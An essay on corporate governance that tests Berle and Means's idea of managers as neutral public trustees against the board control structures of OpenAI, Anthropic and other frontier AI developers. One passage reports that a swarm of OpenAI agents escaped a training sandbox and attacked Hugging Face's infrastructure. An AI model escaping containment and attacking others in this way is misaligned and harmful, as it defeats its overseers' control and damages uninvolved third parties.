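# Berle's idea of managers as neutral public trustees, tested on the governance of frontier AI companies

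## Who owns, who controls and who owes duties in a company

Adolf Berle was an American corporate lawyer who studied who holds power in large companies. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), he and the economist Gardiner Means suggested that control of the great corporations might have to become a "purely neutral technocracy", which would divide income among competing groups according to public policy rather than for the controllers' own gain. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence, have since let people who are supposed to serve the public choose all or most of their directors.

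### Shareholders, directors and officers

A corporation is a legal person that owns its own assets, signs its own contracts and owes its own debts. Its shareholders (American statutes usually call them stockholders) own shares in the corporation, not its buildings or software. A share normally carries a vote and a claim to dividends and, if the company winds up, to part of whatever is left after it pays its creditors.

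Shareholders use their votes mainly to elect directors, who form the board. The board makes the largest decisions and appoints the officers, such as the chief executive and the chief financial officer, who manage the business day to day. One person can hold all three roles. Dario Amodei, for instance, is a shareholder, a director and the chief executive of Anthropic.

In a typical American company, shareholders elect directors once a year, with one vote per share, and the candidates with the most votes win the seats. The sitting board normally draws up the list of candidates, and most lists have exactly as many names as there are seats, so thousands of scattered shareholders rarely unseat anyone. But a holder with more than half the votes can usually fill every seat and remove a director before the term is up, though some companies allow removal only for misconduct or another serious cause.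 Whoever picks the board can also, through the board, replace the chief executive and change what the company does. "Control" here means this practical power to choose the directors and so the company's direction, whoever owns the shares.

Investors often control young technology companies. According to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), venture capital firms usually buy preferred shares, which carry extra privileges, and insist on board seats. Control of the board lets them influence who runs the company, what its budget is and whether to sell it. OpenAI and Anthropic both departed from this pattern.

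### Duties, and to whom they run

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for someone else's benefit. Loyalty rules out using the position for private gain, so a director who sells the company land at twice its value has breached it. Care means, roughly, becoming properly informed before deciding. Directors and officers of an ordinary business corporation owe both duties to the corporation and its shareholders. Employees, customers and neighbors have whatever protection their contracts and the general law give them, but the directors are not their fiduciaries. Shareholders can sue directors for a breach, often on the corporation's behalf, but customers and neighbors can't.

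The norm in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, is that financial returns to shareholders should prevail when safety and profit conflict, according to McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*. They add that the business judgment rule gives safety-minded managers a good deal of room. Under that rule, courts generally decline to second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, on adequate information and without a personal stake. So a board that delays a product over safety worries is probably in little legal danger, especially if it can tie the delay to the company's long-run value. The steadier pressure toward profit comes from the people who elect the board and from executives' own shareholdings.

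### Separating votes from money

A company can issue several classes of shares with the same claim on profits but very different voting power. Founders who want to raise money from outside investors without giving them control use this structure.

Founders can control a company with a small stake if their shares carry extra votes. Suppose a founder holds 10 million shares with ten votes each, and the public holds 90 million with one vote each. The founder owns 10% of the shares but casts 100 million of the 190 million votes, or about 53%. In general, if a founder's shares carry *k* votes each and everyone else's carry one, the founder has a majority when they own more than 1/(*k* + 1) of all shares. For ten-vote shares, the threshold is one-eleventh, or about 9%.

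Multiple share classes used to be unusual. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Big investors have opposed the practice for years but bought the shares anyway. This may not have hurt them, since Ritter also found that technology companies with several classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control is therefore at least compatible with good returns, but these figures don't show that it causes them, because the founders best placed to dictate terms are the ones whose companies investors most want to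 own.

Besides multiplying votes, a company can give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, or fix a class's share of the vote at a set percentage however many other shares exist. Anthropic does both. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single Class T share elects a majority of the directors, and a single Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither share has any claim on profits, unlike the Class A shares sold to the public. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that it had closed its public offering of 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in total. The company had told buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" that comes to a stockholder vote.

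### Organizations without owners

A nonprofit corporation has directors and officers but no shareholders. It may earn a surplus but must spend it on its stated purpose and may not pay it out to private individuals. A charity is a nonprofit with a purpose that the law recognizes as benefiting the public, such as education or the relief of poverty. Its assets must be used for that purpose, so the directors cannot later divide them among themselves, and if the charity closes, what remains normally goes to another charity.

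A nonprofit has no shareholders to elect its directors, so the current board usually picks its successors, an arrangement known as a self-perpetuating board. McDonnell and Rozenshtein see a possibly severe accountability problem here, since a nonprofit lacks the shareholder votes and lawsuits that put at least some limit on a business's board. The main outside check is the state attorney general. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI rests on this role, citing the office's primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets. It also records that the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and its public beneficiaries.

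A second weakness of nonprofits is that they cannot sell shares in themselves, which matters a great deal in an industry as expensive as AI. They can, however, own shares in a business that does. OpenAI's *Our structure* says that the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to help it expand its research.

A trust is a different, older legal device. In an ordinary trust, one person (the settlor) transfers property to another (the trustee), who becomes its legal owner but must manage it for named or identifiable beneficiaries. If a parent leaves money to a trustee for two young children, for example, the trustee owes the children fiduciary duties, and the children can go to court if the trustee squanders the money.

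A purpose trust has no such beneficiaries. The trustee holds the property to advance a stated purpose, such as maintaining a building or keeping a company independent. English and American courts traditionally accepted purpose trusts for charity, which the attorney general can enforce. They refused most others, largely because no one could enforce them. Delaware and many other states have relaxed this rule by statute, and a trust's founding document can now name someone to enforce a purpose that isn't charitable. How much that person can do in practice depends heavily on the document's wording.

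Berle's idea is broader than any of these legal forms. From here on, "public trustee" means a person who holds power over a company for the benefit of the community, whether or not trust law applies. A director of a nonprofit that controls a business could be one, and in principle a chief executive could be too.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) sits between a charity and an ordinary business. It is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic is a PBC, and so is OpenAI's operating business.

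### Who controls the frontier developers

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Its decisions affect many people besides its investors. McDonnell and Rozenshtein sort the possible harms by scale. The smallest harms are to individuals, such as a system giving one user bad health advice. Mass disinformation, surveillance and job loss are larger, and the largest harms come from weapons of mass destruction and AI agents that act against humanity as a whole. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic warned prospective shareholders of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

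Outsiders have already suffered some of the harm. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the company's first year under its new structure, reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped a training sandbox and attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. A firm in Hugging Face's position can complain to regulators or sue over the damage, but it has no vote on who directs OpenAI.

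The usual answer to harms of this kind is regulation. McDonnell and Rozenshtein doubt that it will be enough here: regulators know less than the companies do, the industry may capture them, developers can move abroad, and governments may themselves be racing for military advantage. That leaves some weight on how the companies govern themselves, which comes down in large part to who picks their boards. (Caution has costs too, and the same two scholars worry that a nonprofit might hold back valuable innovation.)

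The table gives the position in December 2026. The first row is a yardstick and describes no particular company.

| Developer | Company whose board decides | Who elects that board |
|---|---|---|
| *Ordinary listed company* | *The company itself* | *All shareholders, one vote per share* |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Group PBC | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints every director |
| Anthropic | Anthropic, PBC | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a purpose trust, elects a majority; the founders' company has 50.1% of the votes for the rest |
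| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, its parent | Shareholders, but founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority of the votes |
| Meta | Meta Platforms | Shareholders, but founder Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes |
| xAI | SpaceX, its parent since February 2026 | Shareholders, but founder Elon Musk holds enough votes to choose the whole board |

At OpenAI, the other investors have no part in appointing directors. But Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition critical of the company, points out that a two-thirds shareholder vote can also remove directors, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. Because the Foundation and the business share most of their directors, those who appoint the business's board are largely appointing themselves.

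Page, Brin and Zuckerberg all rely on shares that carry ten votes each, as in the calculation above. Page and Brin have a majority only when they vote the same way.

Musk's control is the best protected. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) put his share of the votes at 85.1% in May, before the company's planned share offering. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), his Class B shares carry ten votes each and, voting as a separate class, elect a majority of the board. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026), which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, objected that this right to elect a majority would last as long as a single Class B share remained outstanding.

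None of the five developers matches the first row. At the three other than OpenAI and Anthropic, the founders had already taken the decisive votes away from outside investors, so the comparison is not with companies that answer to their shareholders. Freedom from investors is therefore weak evidence of public purpose, since Musk and Zuckerberg both have it and neither holds his votes on anyone else's behalf.

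OpenAI and Anthropic differ in who received the power and on what terms. The Trust's share gives it no claim on Anthropic's profits. The Foundation's interest in OpenAI, by contrast, was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*. That wealth must be used for a charitable purpose, but it still grows when the business does. Outside investors may soon have more at stake too, since OpenAI is considering a stock market listing in 2027, according to *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026).

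Berle and Means's idea of neutral control requires more than a change in who holds the votes. A neutral controller would have to weigh the claims of investors, employees, users and people who have never used the product, even when the result costs the company money. OpenAI and Anthropic have taken power from investors and given it to trustees, in Berle's broad sense of the word. Do those trustees use it neutrally, for the public?

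## What Berle argued about corporate power between 1931 and 1959

In "Corporate Powers as Powers in Trust", a 1931 article in the *Harvard Law Review*, Berle argued that managers hold all their powers for the benefit of the shareholders, in proportion to what each owns. He wanted courts to stop managers from enriching themselves. He first suggested that managers might weigh the claims of investors, workers, customers and the community in his 1932 book, and he hedged the idea heavily.

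### Powers held in trust for shareholders

Berle knew the managers of his day firsthand. Nicholas Lemann writes in a biographical account that Berle settled in New York as a Wall Street corporation lawyer and practiced in his own firm from 1924. Statutes and charters of the period gave boards broad powers to issue shares, withhold dividends, amend the charter or merge. A board could use those powers against some of its shareholders without violating their literal terms.

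As a remedy, Berle proposed that corporate action "must be twice tested" (quoted in Bishop, 2014, *Who Is Adolf Berle, Jr*). A court would first ask whether the board had the power to act and used it in the proper form. It would then apply rules of fairness like those that bind a trustee. Suppose a board issues new shares to a friend, at a fair price, just before a contested election. The company loses nothing and the paperwork is in order, so the decision passes the first test. It fails the second because the board's purpose is to stay in office by diluting everyone else's votes.

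Berle and Means described large gaps in the existing law in their 1932 book, in a chapter on the legal position of management. Most American courts held that a director owed duties to the corporation but not to individual shareholders. So a director who learned that the company had struck oil could buy shares from someone who hadn't heard the news, and keep the profit. One of the two men had sat in a meeting where a company's president was planning to redeem preferred shares for $110 each while they traded at about $60. The president would not tell his board until he could tell the public at the same time, because he expected some of the directors to buy the stock.

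As shareholders lose practical power, Berle and Means reasoned, a duty they can enforce in court becomes the only real protection they have. An investor who neither chooses the management nor has a legal claim against it owns a piece of paper, and its value depends on the controllers' good nature, good faith or self-interest. (Anthropic's public shareholders are halfway to that position, since they lack the votes but keep the legal claim.)

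### Dodd's objection

In *For Whom Are Corporate Managers Trustees?*, the Harvard law professor E. Merrick Dodd (1932) agreed with Berle about managers who enrich themselves. But he objected to putting more emphasis on the view that corporations exist only to make money for shareholders when public opinion was moving the other way.

Dodd pointed out that the law had never treated all business as purely private. Innkeepers and carriers had long owed the public adequate service at reasonable rates, and by 1932 an interstate railroad needed a regulator's consent even to issue new securities. But he saw that regulation alone didn't prove his point, since a manager can obey every rule and still work only for the shareholders. He therefore turned to managers' attitudes. He thought that owners who run their own firms can come to see business as a profession with public duties, but that absentee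 shareholders, many of whom have never seen the property, will not. If large companies were to develop a sense of professional duty, it would have to be through their managers, and the law would have to leave managers free to act on it.

Dodd's main evidence was a 1929 speech by Owen D. Young of General Electric. Young said he saw himself as a trustee of an institution rather than an attorney for the investors. He said those with an interest in the company included its more than 50,000 stockholders, its nearly 100,000 workers, its customers and the general public. Dodd also cited corporate giving. The New York Telephone Company had reportedly spent $233,000 on charity in three years, more than half of it on unemployment relief. But courts traditionally allowed such gifts only where the company stood to benefit.

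A trustee may not be generous with a beneficiary's property, so gifts like these are hard to defend if a corporation is nothing more than its shareholders. Dodd answered that an organized group is a real body, distinct from its members. On this view, managers owe their loyalty to the institution and may spend its money as a socially responsible person would.

Dodd was more cautious than his reputation suggests. He allowed that managers might be too close to profit-seeking capital to protect anyone else, that less scrupulous competitors might undercut the public-spirited ones, and that serving groups with conflicting interests might be an impossible task that gave managers "dangerous powers". He also noticed that managers who want to keep their power have a selfish reason to present themselves as everyone's guardians, because if they represent only investors, someone else will have to protect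 workers and customers. He asked whether voluntary experiments in social responsibility would break the law, and concluded that they would not. A few executives' speeches and some charitable donations are decent evidence for that limited claim, but very little evidence that the experiments would work.

### Berle's reply

Berle (1932) replied in the same volume of the journal. He began by conceding that Dodd's argument was "not only sound but familiar" as social theory, and said he had made it himself in 1930. He agreed that great industrial managers functioned more as princes and ministers than as merchants, but objected that none of them behaved accordingly. The men in control did not accept responsibilities to the community, their bankers and lawyers did not advise them to, and he saw no mechanism that would make them.

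Berle then argued that lawyers should keep insisting on managers' duty to shareholders until somebody could offer "a clear and reasonably enforceable scheme of responsibilities to someone else". The alternative, in his view, was to hand economic power to the people already running the companies "with a pious wish that something nice will come out of it all". A court could enforce the duty to shareholders, but no one could enforce a broader duty to the community. Managers freed from the old duty would therefore answer to nobody, he argued, and would press their own claims on the company's wealth.

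He also thought shareholders deserved protection on social grounds. He estimated that there were between five and eight million of them, and added bondholders, savings-bank depositors and life insurance policyholders. With their families, he estimated, they made up at least half the population. They relied on their savings in sickness and old age, and when managers wasted those savings, the community paid for their relief. This argument became weaker after Congress created Social Security in 1935, and it is weaker wherever the state supports people who have no savings.

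Berle accepted that the shareholders' priority might change. He thought they might become equal participants with other claimants, or might keep their right to whatever remained after labor, customers and the community had taken larger shares. He believed the law should allow for either outcome. He objected only to giving managers uncontrolled power in the hope that they would bring about such a change. He added that even a benevolent absolutism of corporate administrators "might be unsafe".

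Dodd and Berle were partly answering different questions. Dodd asked what the law should permit managers to do, while Berle asked what anyone could make them do. Berle had the stronger argument on his own question, because Dodd named no one outside the company who could hold a manager to the wider duty. But Berle offered no scheme in the article either, and his position could postpone change indefinitely. Shareholders would keep their priority until someone designed a replacement, and the lawyers best placed to design one had clients who benefited from the delay.

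### The two hundred largest companies

*The Modern Corporation and Private Property* came out the same year as this exchange. Much of its force came from Gardiner Means's figures on the 200 largest American companies outside banking. *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (Means, 1931) had already set out the underlying method. Means distinguished three things that people usually treat as one: having an interest in a company, having power over it (control, as defined earlier), and managing it from day to day. He sorted companies by how the controllers kept that power.

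| Type of control | How the controllers keep it | Example from Means |
|---|---|---|
| Almost complete ownership | They own all or nearly all the shares | Henry Ford and his family at Ford |
| Majority control | They own more than half the shares | Rare among the largest companies |
| Legal device | Chains of holding companies, shares with no votes or extra votes, voting trusts | The Van Sweringen brothers, who controlled eight railroads with over $2 billion in assets through an investment of under $20 million |
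| Minority control | They own a large minority stake and attract other holders' proxies | John D. Rockefeller Jr. at Standard Oil of Indiana, with 14.5% of the voting stock |
| Management control | Shares are so scattered that management's own proxy committee elects the board | The Pennsylvania Railroad, whose largest shareholder had 0.34% |

The Rockefeller case shows how small the difference can be between the last two types. Rockefeller asked the company's chairman, Colonel Stewart, to resign over his part in some transactions, and Stewart refused. Both men then sought shareholders' proxies for the March 1929 election of directors. Stewart had the support of the sitting board, and the company declared a 50% stock dividend during the contest. Rockefeller won with 59% of the outstanding votes. Means observed that if Rockefeller had lost, managers with no significant ownership would have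 been in control. Under management control the board in effect picks its own successors. The closest parallel Means could find was the Catholic Church, where the pope appoints the cardinals and the cardinals elect the next pope.

In an aside, Means discussed voting trusts, in which shareholders hand their votes to trustees for a term of years and keep only the right to dividends. Other controllers could buy, sell or inherit their power, often without the public knowing who held it. Voting trustees publicly accepted a defined job, and Means called their control "open, substantially inalienable, and therefore responsible". But making control open and hard to transfer does not necessarily make it responsible. In one of his examples, the trust over the Interborough Rapid Transit Company, the term was five years but could be renewed five times without any action by the investors, so the trustees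 could stay for thirty years.

*The Modern Corporation and Private Property Revisited* (Bratton, 2020) reports that, in the final count, management controlled 44% of the 200 companies by number and 58% by value. Legal devices accounted for another 22% by value. Means also projected that 200 corporations would carry on 70% of economic activity by 1950 if the companies' share kept growing at the same rate, but that prediction failed.

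Berle and Means illustrated the consequences for shareholders with an example in *The Divergence of Interest Between Ownership and Control*. Controllers who own 60% of a company make an improper profit of $1 million by selling it property. As shareholders they bear $600,000 of the company's loss, so they come out $400,000 ahead. In general, a controller who owns a fraction *s* of the shares and takes an amount *G* from the company keeps (1 − *s*)*G*, which grows as the stake shrinks. No director of the Pennsylvania Railroad held as much as 0.1% of its stock, so a director there would have kept more than $999,000 of the same $1 million.

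Berle and Means pointed out that controllers could act against the owners' interests without stealing from them. Controllers might reinvest profits to build an empire or, out of professional pride, treat workers better or make a better product than long-run profit would justify. Because the separation of ownership from control gave them this freedom, it made public service possible as well as plunder. Berle and Means called the result "a new form of absolutism", run by "new princes", and said that the problems of control had become problems of economic government.

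Bratton describes a later test of whether managers abused this freedom. The economists George Stigler and Claire Friedland looked for a link between type of control and executives' pay in three sets of data from the period and found none. The type of control made a significant difference to profits in only one of five comparisons. These results count against the idea that management-controlled companies systematically cheated their shareholders, at least through salaries. They have less bearing on corporate power. Means, who was still defending the book in the 1980s, said its central concern had been the concentration of the economy in a few large companies.

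### The last chapter

The phrase "purely neutral technocracy" comes from the book's short final chapter, whose argument Bratton and Wachter trace in *Tracking Berle's Footsteps*. In the chapter, Berle and Means argued that demands on the great corporations were inevitable, because people who hold economic power want to keep it and people subject to it want to redirect it or share in its benefits. They then considered three possible responses.

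Berle and Means wanted corporations to serve the wider community, with neither owners nor controllers having the final claim. They preferred this to two alternatives. They thought leaving the controllers free would risk "a corporate oligarchy with the probability of an era of corporate plundering". Courts could instead hold managers strictly to a trust for the shareholders, as Berle had proposed in 1931. That would curb the plundering, but the country's industry would then be run for the benefit of "inactive and irresponsible" shareholders, who had given up both the work and the responsibility of ownership.

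They attached conditions to it. The community first had to put forward its demands "with clarity and force". Shareholders' rights would give way once "a convincing system of community obligations" existed and people generally accepted it. Until then, strict enforcement of those rights would be a temporary protection against the controllers. For example, they imagined corporate leaders proposing a program of fair wages, security for employees, reasonable service to the public and stable business. If the community accepted the program as a sensible solution, shareholders would have to accept smaller profits. Berle had put the same condition to Dodd, that the duty to shareholders should not be relaxed until obligations to someone else were in place.

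The famous sentence appears only after all this. In it, Berle and Means write that it is "conceivable", and "seems almost essential if the corporate system is to survive", that control "should develop into" a purely neutral technocracy, which would balance the claims of different groups and give each a share of the income "on the basis of public policy rather than private cupidity". The sentence combines a forecast with a demand, and both depend on conditions that Berle and Means did not think anyone had met. They were not reporting that managers already behaved this way. Earlier in the same book they had called them economic autocrats, and in his reply to Dodd, Berle had said flatly that the controllers of industry accepted no responsibilities to the community.

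The sentence is also about dividing income. The neutral controllers would adjust wages, prices and dividends, and Berle and Means did not discuss how they should handle a product that might injure strangers. Bratton reports that Means argued in his doctoral dissertation that managers of large companies set prices themselves and then held them, so that supply and demand no longer corrected the economy, and that this helped explain why the Depression lasted. Neutral technocrats could improve matters by setting prices and output with the whole economy in view. Harvard awarded Means the doctorate, but his committee rejected the part of the dissertation that contained this theory.

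Berle and Means concluded that a corporation could now compete with the state on equal terms and might even replace it as the main form of social organization. They suggested that corporate law might be "a potential constitutional law for the new economic state" (quoted in Tsuk 2005, *From Pluralism to Individualism*).

### Conscience and public consensus

The United States tried something like the third course almost at once. Berle had joined Franklin Roosevelt's circle of advisers during the 1932 campaign, and in June 1933 Congress passed the National Industrial Recovery Act, under which industries drew up codes of fair competition with the government. The act relied on cooperation that never developed, and the Supreme Court struck it down in 1935. Bratton and Wachter report that Berle accepted the failure and came to regard the act as an experiment suited only to an emergency.

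After the Second World War, Berle treated large corporations as a settled fact. Berle (1950) divided the industrial world into industries run by states and industries run by private collectives, meaning corporations. In a December paper, Berle (1954) wrote that "our grandfathers were afraid of bigness," whereas his own generation relied on it.

That year, in *The 20th Century Capitalist Revolution*, he also conceded that his old argument with Dodd had been settled, at least for the time being, in favor of Dodd's view that managers hold their powers for the whole community. The law had moved toward that view. In 1953 the Supreme Court of New Jersey had upheld a manufacturer's gift to Princeton University, the kind of spending that Dodd had struggled to justify under the older cases. But Berle was conceding only that courts and companies now behaved this way. In a 1959 foreword to a volume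 of essays on the corporation, he said he was still not convinced that this was the right outcome.

In the book, Berle proposed a corporate conscience as the answer to unchecked power. His model came from medieval England, where subjects who could get no remedy from the ordinary courts petitioned the king, whose chancellor dealt with their cases as a matter of conscience. Over the centuries this practice hardened into a court with its own rules, and Berle hoped that the moral restraint of corporate managers might develop into something similarly firm. The same court created the law of trusts, so he was drawing on the tradition he had used in 1931. The analogy is only partly encouraging, since the chancellor's decisions became dependable when legal rules replaced his conscience as their basis.

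*Power Without Property* (1959) argued that ownership and control were separating further, because pension funds and other institutions were buying shares on behalf of millions of people who had no say in how the funds voted. Berle found a new source of legitimacy for corporate power in what he called the public consensus, a body of widely held ideas about which uses of power are wrong. Professors, specialists, journalists and respected politicians would express this consensus, and managers who defied it could expect the public to demand state intervention.

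By his own standard of 1932, this was a step down. No one can sue to enforce a manager's conscience, and public opinion works slowly and only on what the public can see. The best defense comes from Bratton and Wachter, who argue that postwar Berle assumed a strong regulatory state. On their account, managers attended to the public because ignoring it would bring new regulation, and that threat made them "quasi-public servants" whether they liked it or not. The consensus therefore depended on the government for enforcement, and managers would lose their reason to listen if the threat of regulation faded. Berle (1962) made a similar argument in *A New Look at Management Responsibility*, telling an audience in Michigan that big business has only a conditional right to exist.

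### Rival readings of Berle

Many corporate lawyers remember Berle as the founder of shareholder primacy, the view that directors should put shareholders' financial interests first. Both the 1931 article and the reply to Dodd can be read this way. The article is still in use; Bishop reports that a Delaware judge, J. Travis Laster, quoted it in an October 2014 ruling. Tsuk traces how Berle's concern with corporate power dropped out of view. Scholars who favored deregulation reread the 1932 book as a study of how scattered ownership affects efficiency, then argued that markets had solved the problem. The shareholder primacy reading can't be right about what Berle thought, because it leaves out the "until" in his reply to Dodd.

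Bratton and Wachter read Berle as a corporatist. Under corporatism, the government agrees with organized groups such as business and labor on what the public interest requires and expects those groups to carry it out. On this reading, neutral technocrats would be experts who follow the instructions of an elected government, with no license to decide for themselves what is good for society. Bratton and Wachter conclude that the book's last chapter has nothing to offer "a modern proponent of corporate social responsibility in a deregulatory state". Their strongest evidence is a speech that Berle and his wife Beatrice wrote for Roosevelt in September 1932, which overlaps heavily with the chapter and calls for "an economic constitutional order".

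The chapter itself is less definite than this. It refers to the community and to public policy without saying who would write the policy, and in its one worked example corporate leaders propose the program and the public accepts it. It also speculates, without alarm, that corporate power might come to eclipse the state's, which is an odd position for believers in government direction. Bratton and Wachter say in a footnote on that passage that they do not believe corporations were meant to set the goals. They may well be right about Berle's intentions, given his political activity that year. Tsuk prefers to call him a legal pluralist who saw corporations as centers of power comparable to the state and wanted to put them under similar limits. On either account, the standard that managers must meet comes from outside the company.

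A more hostile reading treats Berle as a founder of managerialism, the belief that professional managers should run large organizations with wide discretion. *The Rejection of Industrial Democracy by Berle and Means* describes their book as a major source of the managerialist thinking that prevailed from the 1930s to the 1970s. It argues that they turned away from industrial democracy, a formal say for workers in running their company. The book contains some support for this. Berle and Means noted that a few states already allowed employees to elect directors and that companies rarely used the option, but they did not pursue the idea. Bratton and Wachter reply that Berle did want labor at the government's bargaining table. However, a seat in national negotiations gives workers no vote on who runs their company. In the technocracy sentence, workers are one of the groups whose share somebody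 else decides.

Other scholars emphasize different themes in Berle and Means's book. Smith, Tennent and Russell, in *Berle and Means' The Modern Corporation and Private Property*, see an early theory of companies run for everyone with a stake in them, and connect it to Berle and Means's military service. Beaudreau, in *On the Origins of The Modern Corporation and Private Property*, thinks the two men worried mainly that the economy kept producing less than it could. One contemporary estimate put the shortfall at 16 or 17% for most of the 1920s. Means's later remarks give Beaudreau's reading some support.

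Critics have often objected that managers freed from shareholders do not behave neutrally. Shibata, in *Berle and Means' Joint-stock Corporation Thesis*, replies that Berle and Means's real purpose was to justify social regulation of giant companies. If so, evidence of selfish managers doesn't refute them, since they had said much the same themselves. It would count against someone who gave managers public power and assumed they would use it neutrally.

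## What a neutral public trustee would have to be

Berle and Means never set out their case for neutral control step by step. The version below draws on the last chapter of their 1932 book and Berle's later writing about conscience and consensus.

1. Control of the largest companies has passed from their owners to other people.
2. Those people can use it for themselves or for the community.
3. The community can state what it wants from the companies, and people can broadly agree on it.
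4. Conscience, public opinion or law will make the controllers comply.
5. So control can become neutral.

The conclusion depends on every step before it, and the step about compliance is the weakest. Berle himself told Dodd that he saw no mechanism for it. Gane (2022), in *Neoliberalism and the Defence of the Corporation*, also finds that the book does not clearly explain what would drive controllers toward neutrality.

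### Do the controllers have any freedom?

In 1982 the Hoover Institution held a conference for the book's fiftieth anniversary, and most of the speakers attacked it. The economist Harold Demsetz doubted that owners would ever give up control to managers who ignored them. He argued that if managers shirked, investors could gather a large enough block of shares to discipline or remove them. Robert Hessen, a fellow of the institution, pointed out that large partnerships also hire managers to run other people's money, so the separation of ownership from control was a matter of degree.

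Neither point shows that scattered shareholders run large companies. *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?*, a survey of the historical research, accepts that American companies vary a good deal but concludes that the separation of ownership and control is still an appropriate reference point. That separation is less open to dispute at the frontier AI developers, whose share structures openly give control to founders or trustees.

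At the Hoover conference, Stigler and Friedland (1983), in *The Literature of Economics*, presented the comparisons of pay and profits mentioned earlier. According to Bratton, they related executives' salaries from the late 1920s and 1930s to company size and type of control. In simplified form, they estimated

salary = *a* + *b* × log(assets) + *c* × *M*

where *M* is 1 if management controls the company and 0 if a large shareholder does. Bigger companies pay more, and the assets term allows for that. So *c* measures how much extra executives earn when no large owner is watching them, and it should be clearly positive if managers were helping themselves. They found no sign that it was.

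They ran a similar test on profits, reasoning that if Berle and Means were right, companies with a dominant shareholder should do better. Only one of their five results was significant, and it could easily be luck. At the usual 5% threshold, five independent tests of an effect that doesn't exist will produce at least one significant result about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵).

Salaries are only the most visible way to take money out of a company. Berle and Means's examples were property deals and trading on inside information, which don't appear in salary data. A large enough theft should reduce profits, but profits vary so much for other reasons that a small one could go unnoticed.

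If the result is right, though, it poses a problem for the idea of neutral control. Competition and watchful investors may have left managers no room to enrich themselves, in which case they also had no room to raise wages or hold back a dangerous product at the shareholders' expense. Or managers may have had the freedom to enrich themselves and not abused it, which would fit Berle's idea much better. Salary and profit figures can't show which explanation is right.

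### Who decides what the community wants?

Suppose a chief executive holds down prices to fight inflation, or cuts pollution by more than the law and the company's own interests require. In *A Friedman doctrine*, the economist Milton Friedman (1970) objected that this executive is spending the shareholders' money if returns fall, the customers' if prices rise and the employees' if wages drop. Friedman argued that the executive is in effect imposing a tax and deciding how to spend it. Governments do this under constitutions, elections and courts, whereas the chief executive is "simultaneously legislator, executive and jurist". Friedman concluded that if executives are to act as civil servants, a political process should select them.

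He also doubted that they would know what to do. An executive is presumably an expert in making or selling the company's product, but nobody chose him for his knowledge of inflation. Holding down the price might reduce inflation, or it might just move customers' spending elsewhere or cause shortages. An executive who knew the answer would still have to decide how much cost to impose on each group.

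Friedrich Hayek had made a related argument ten years earlier in *The Corporation in a Democratic Society* (1960), where he proposed confining corporations to one goal, the profitable use of the capital that stockholders entrust to them. He presented this as a way to limit corporate power, since managers who may pursue any public good they believe in have many more excuses for using the company's resources as they like.

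These objections weaken Berle's postwar hopes for managers' consciences more than the argument of the 1932 book, which required the community to put forward its demands first. But if the community has written those demands into law, managers only have to obey, and a neutral trustee adds little. If it hasn't, the trustee has to decide what the public interest is, and so acts as the unelected civil servant Friedman described.

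Almost everyone agrees that a company should not help people build biological weapons, but people disagree about how much risk of that to accept in return for a better medical research tool. Somebody has to decide, and a trustee could be useful there by applying a widely shared aim to a case that no statute covers.

Friedman anticipated the objection that some problems are too urgent to wait for politics. He answered that people who say this have failed to persuade a majority and want to get their way undemocratically. That is a fair response to a company that funds causes voters have rejected. It is less convincing when a technology is so new that legislators have not considered it, because no one has yet failed to persuade a majority.

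He also made an exception, which matters for OpenAI and Anthropic, for corporations set up for a charitable purpose, such as running a hospital or a school. Their managers should provide that service rather than seek profit. Investors who knowingly buy into a business with a declared public purpose are in a somewhat similar position. Rock (2023) discusses corporate purpose starting from the view that a corporation is a kind of contract with default terms. He asks how a company can contract out of those terms, and how the law treats surprise departures from the original commitments.

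Shareholders who have consented in this way have little ground to complain that trustees are spending their money. Their consent does not protect people outside the company, who agreed to no such terms and may suffer if the trustees misjudge the public interest.

### What would make the controllers comply?

Berle's postwar answer relied partly on a corporate conscience, by which he meant the consciences of the people who run companies. The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling thought the idea of a corporate conscience was confused, because they saw a firm as a web of contracts among individuals. In a line that Gane quotes, they wrote that it can no more be responsible "than can a lump of coal". The people who run a firm are still capable of responsibility, though it is less clear whether their position allows them to act on it.

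Henry Manne, a law professor, argued in the 1960s that takeovers discipline managers. According to the Mercatus Center's *The Leveraged Invisible Hand*, he saw a low share price as an opportunity to buy a badly run company and replace its managers. Managers who spend generously on public causes can be replaced the same way. Suppose a company would be worth $10 billion if its managers cared only about profit, but they spend so much on public causes that its shares are worth $8 billion. If a buyer pays $9 billion and cancels the spending, the buyer and the old shareholders each gain $1 billion.

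In practice, hostile takeovers are difficult and expensive, so managers have more freedom than this example suggests. Special control shares can remove the threat entirely. Someone who bought every Class A share in Anthropic would still not gain the right to elect most of its directors, because that right belongs to the Class T share. The arrangement protects trustees from being bought out, whether they are conscientious, lazy or self-serving.

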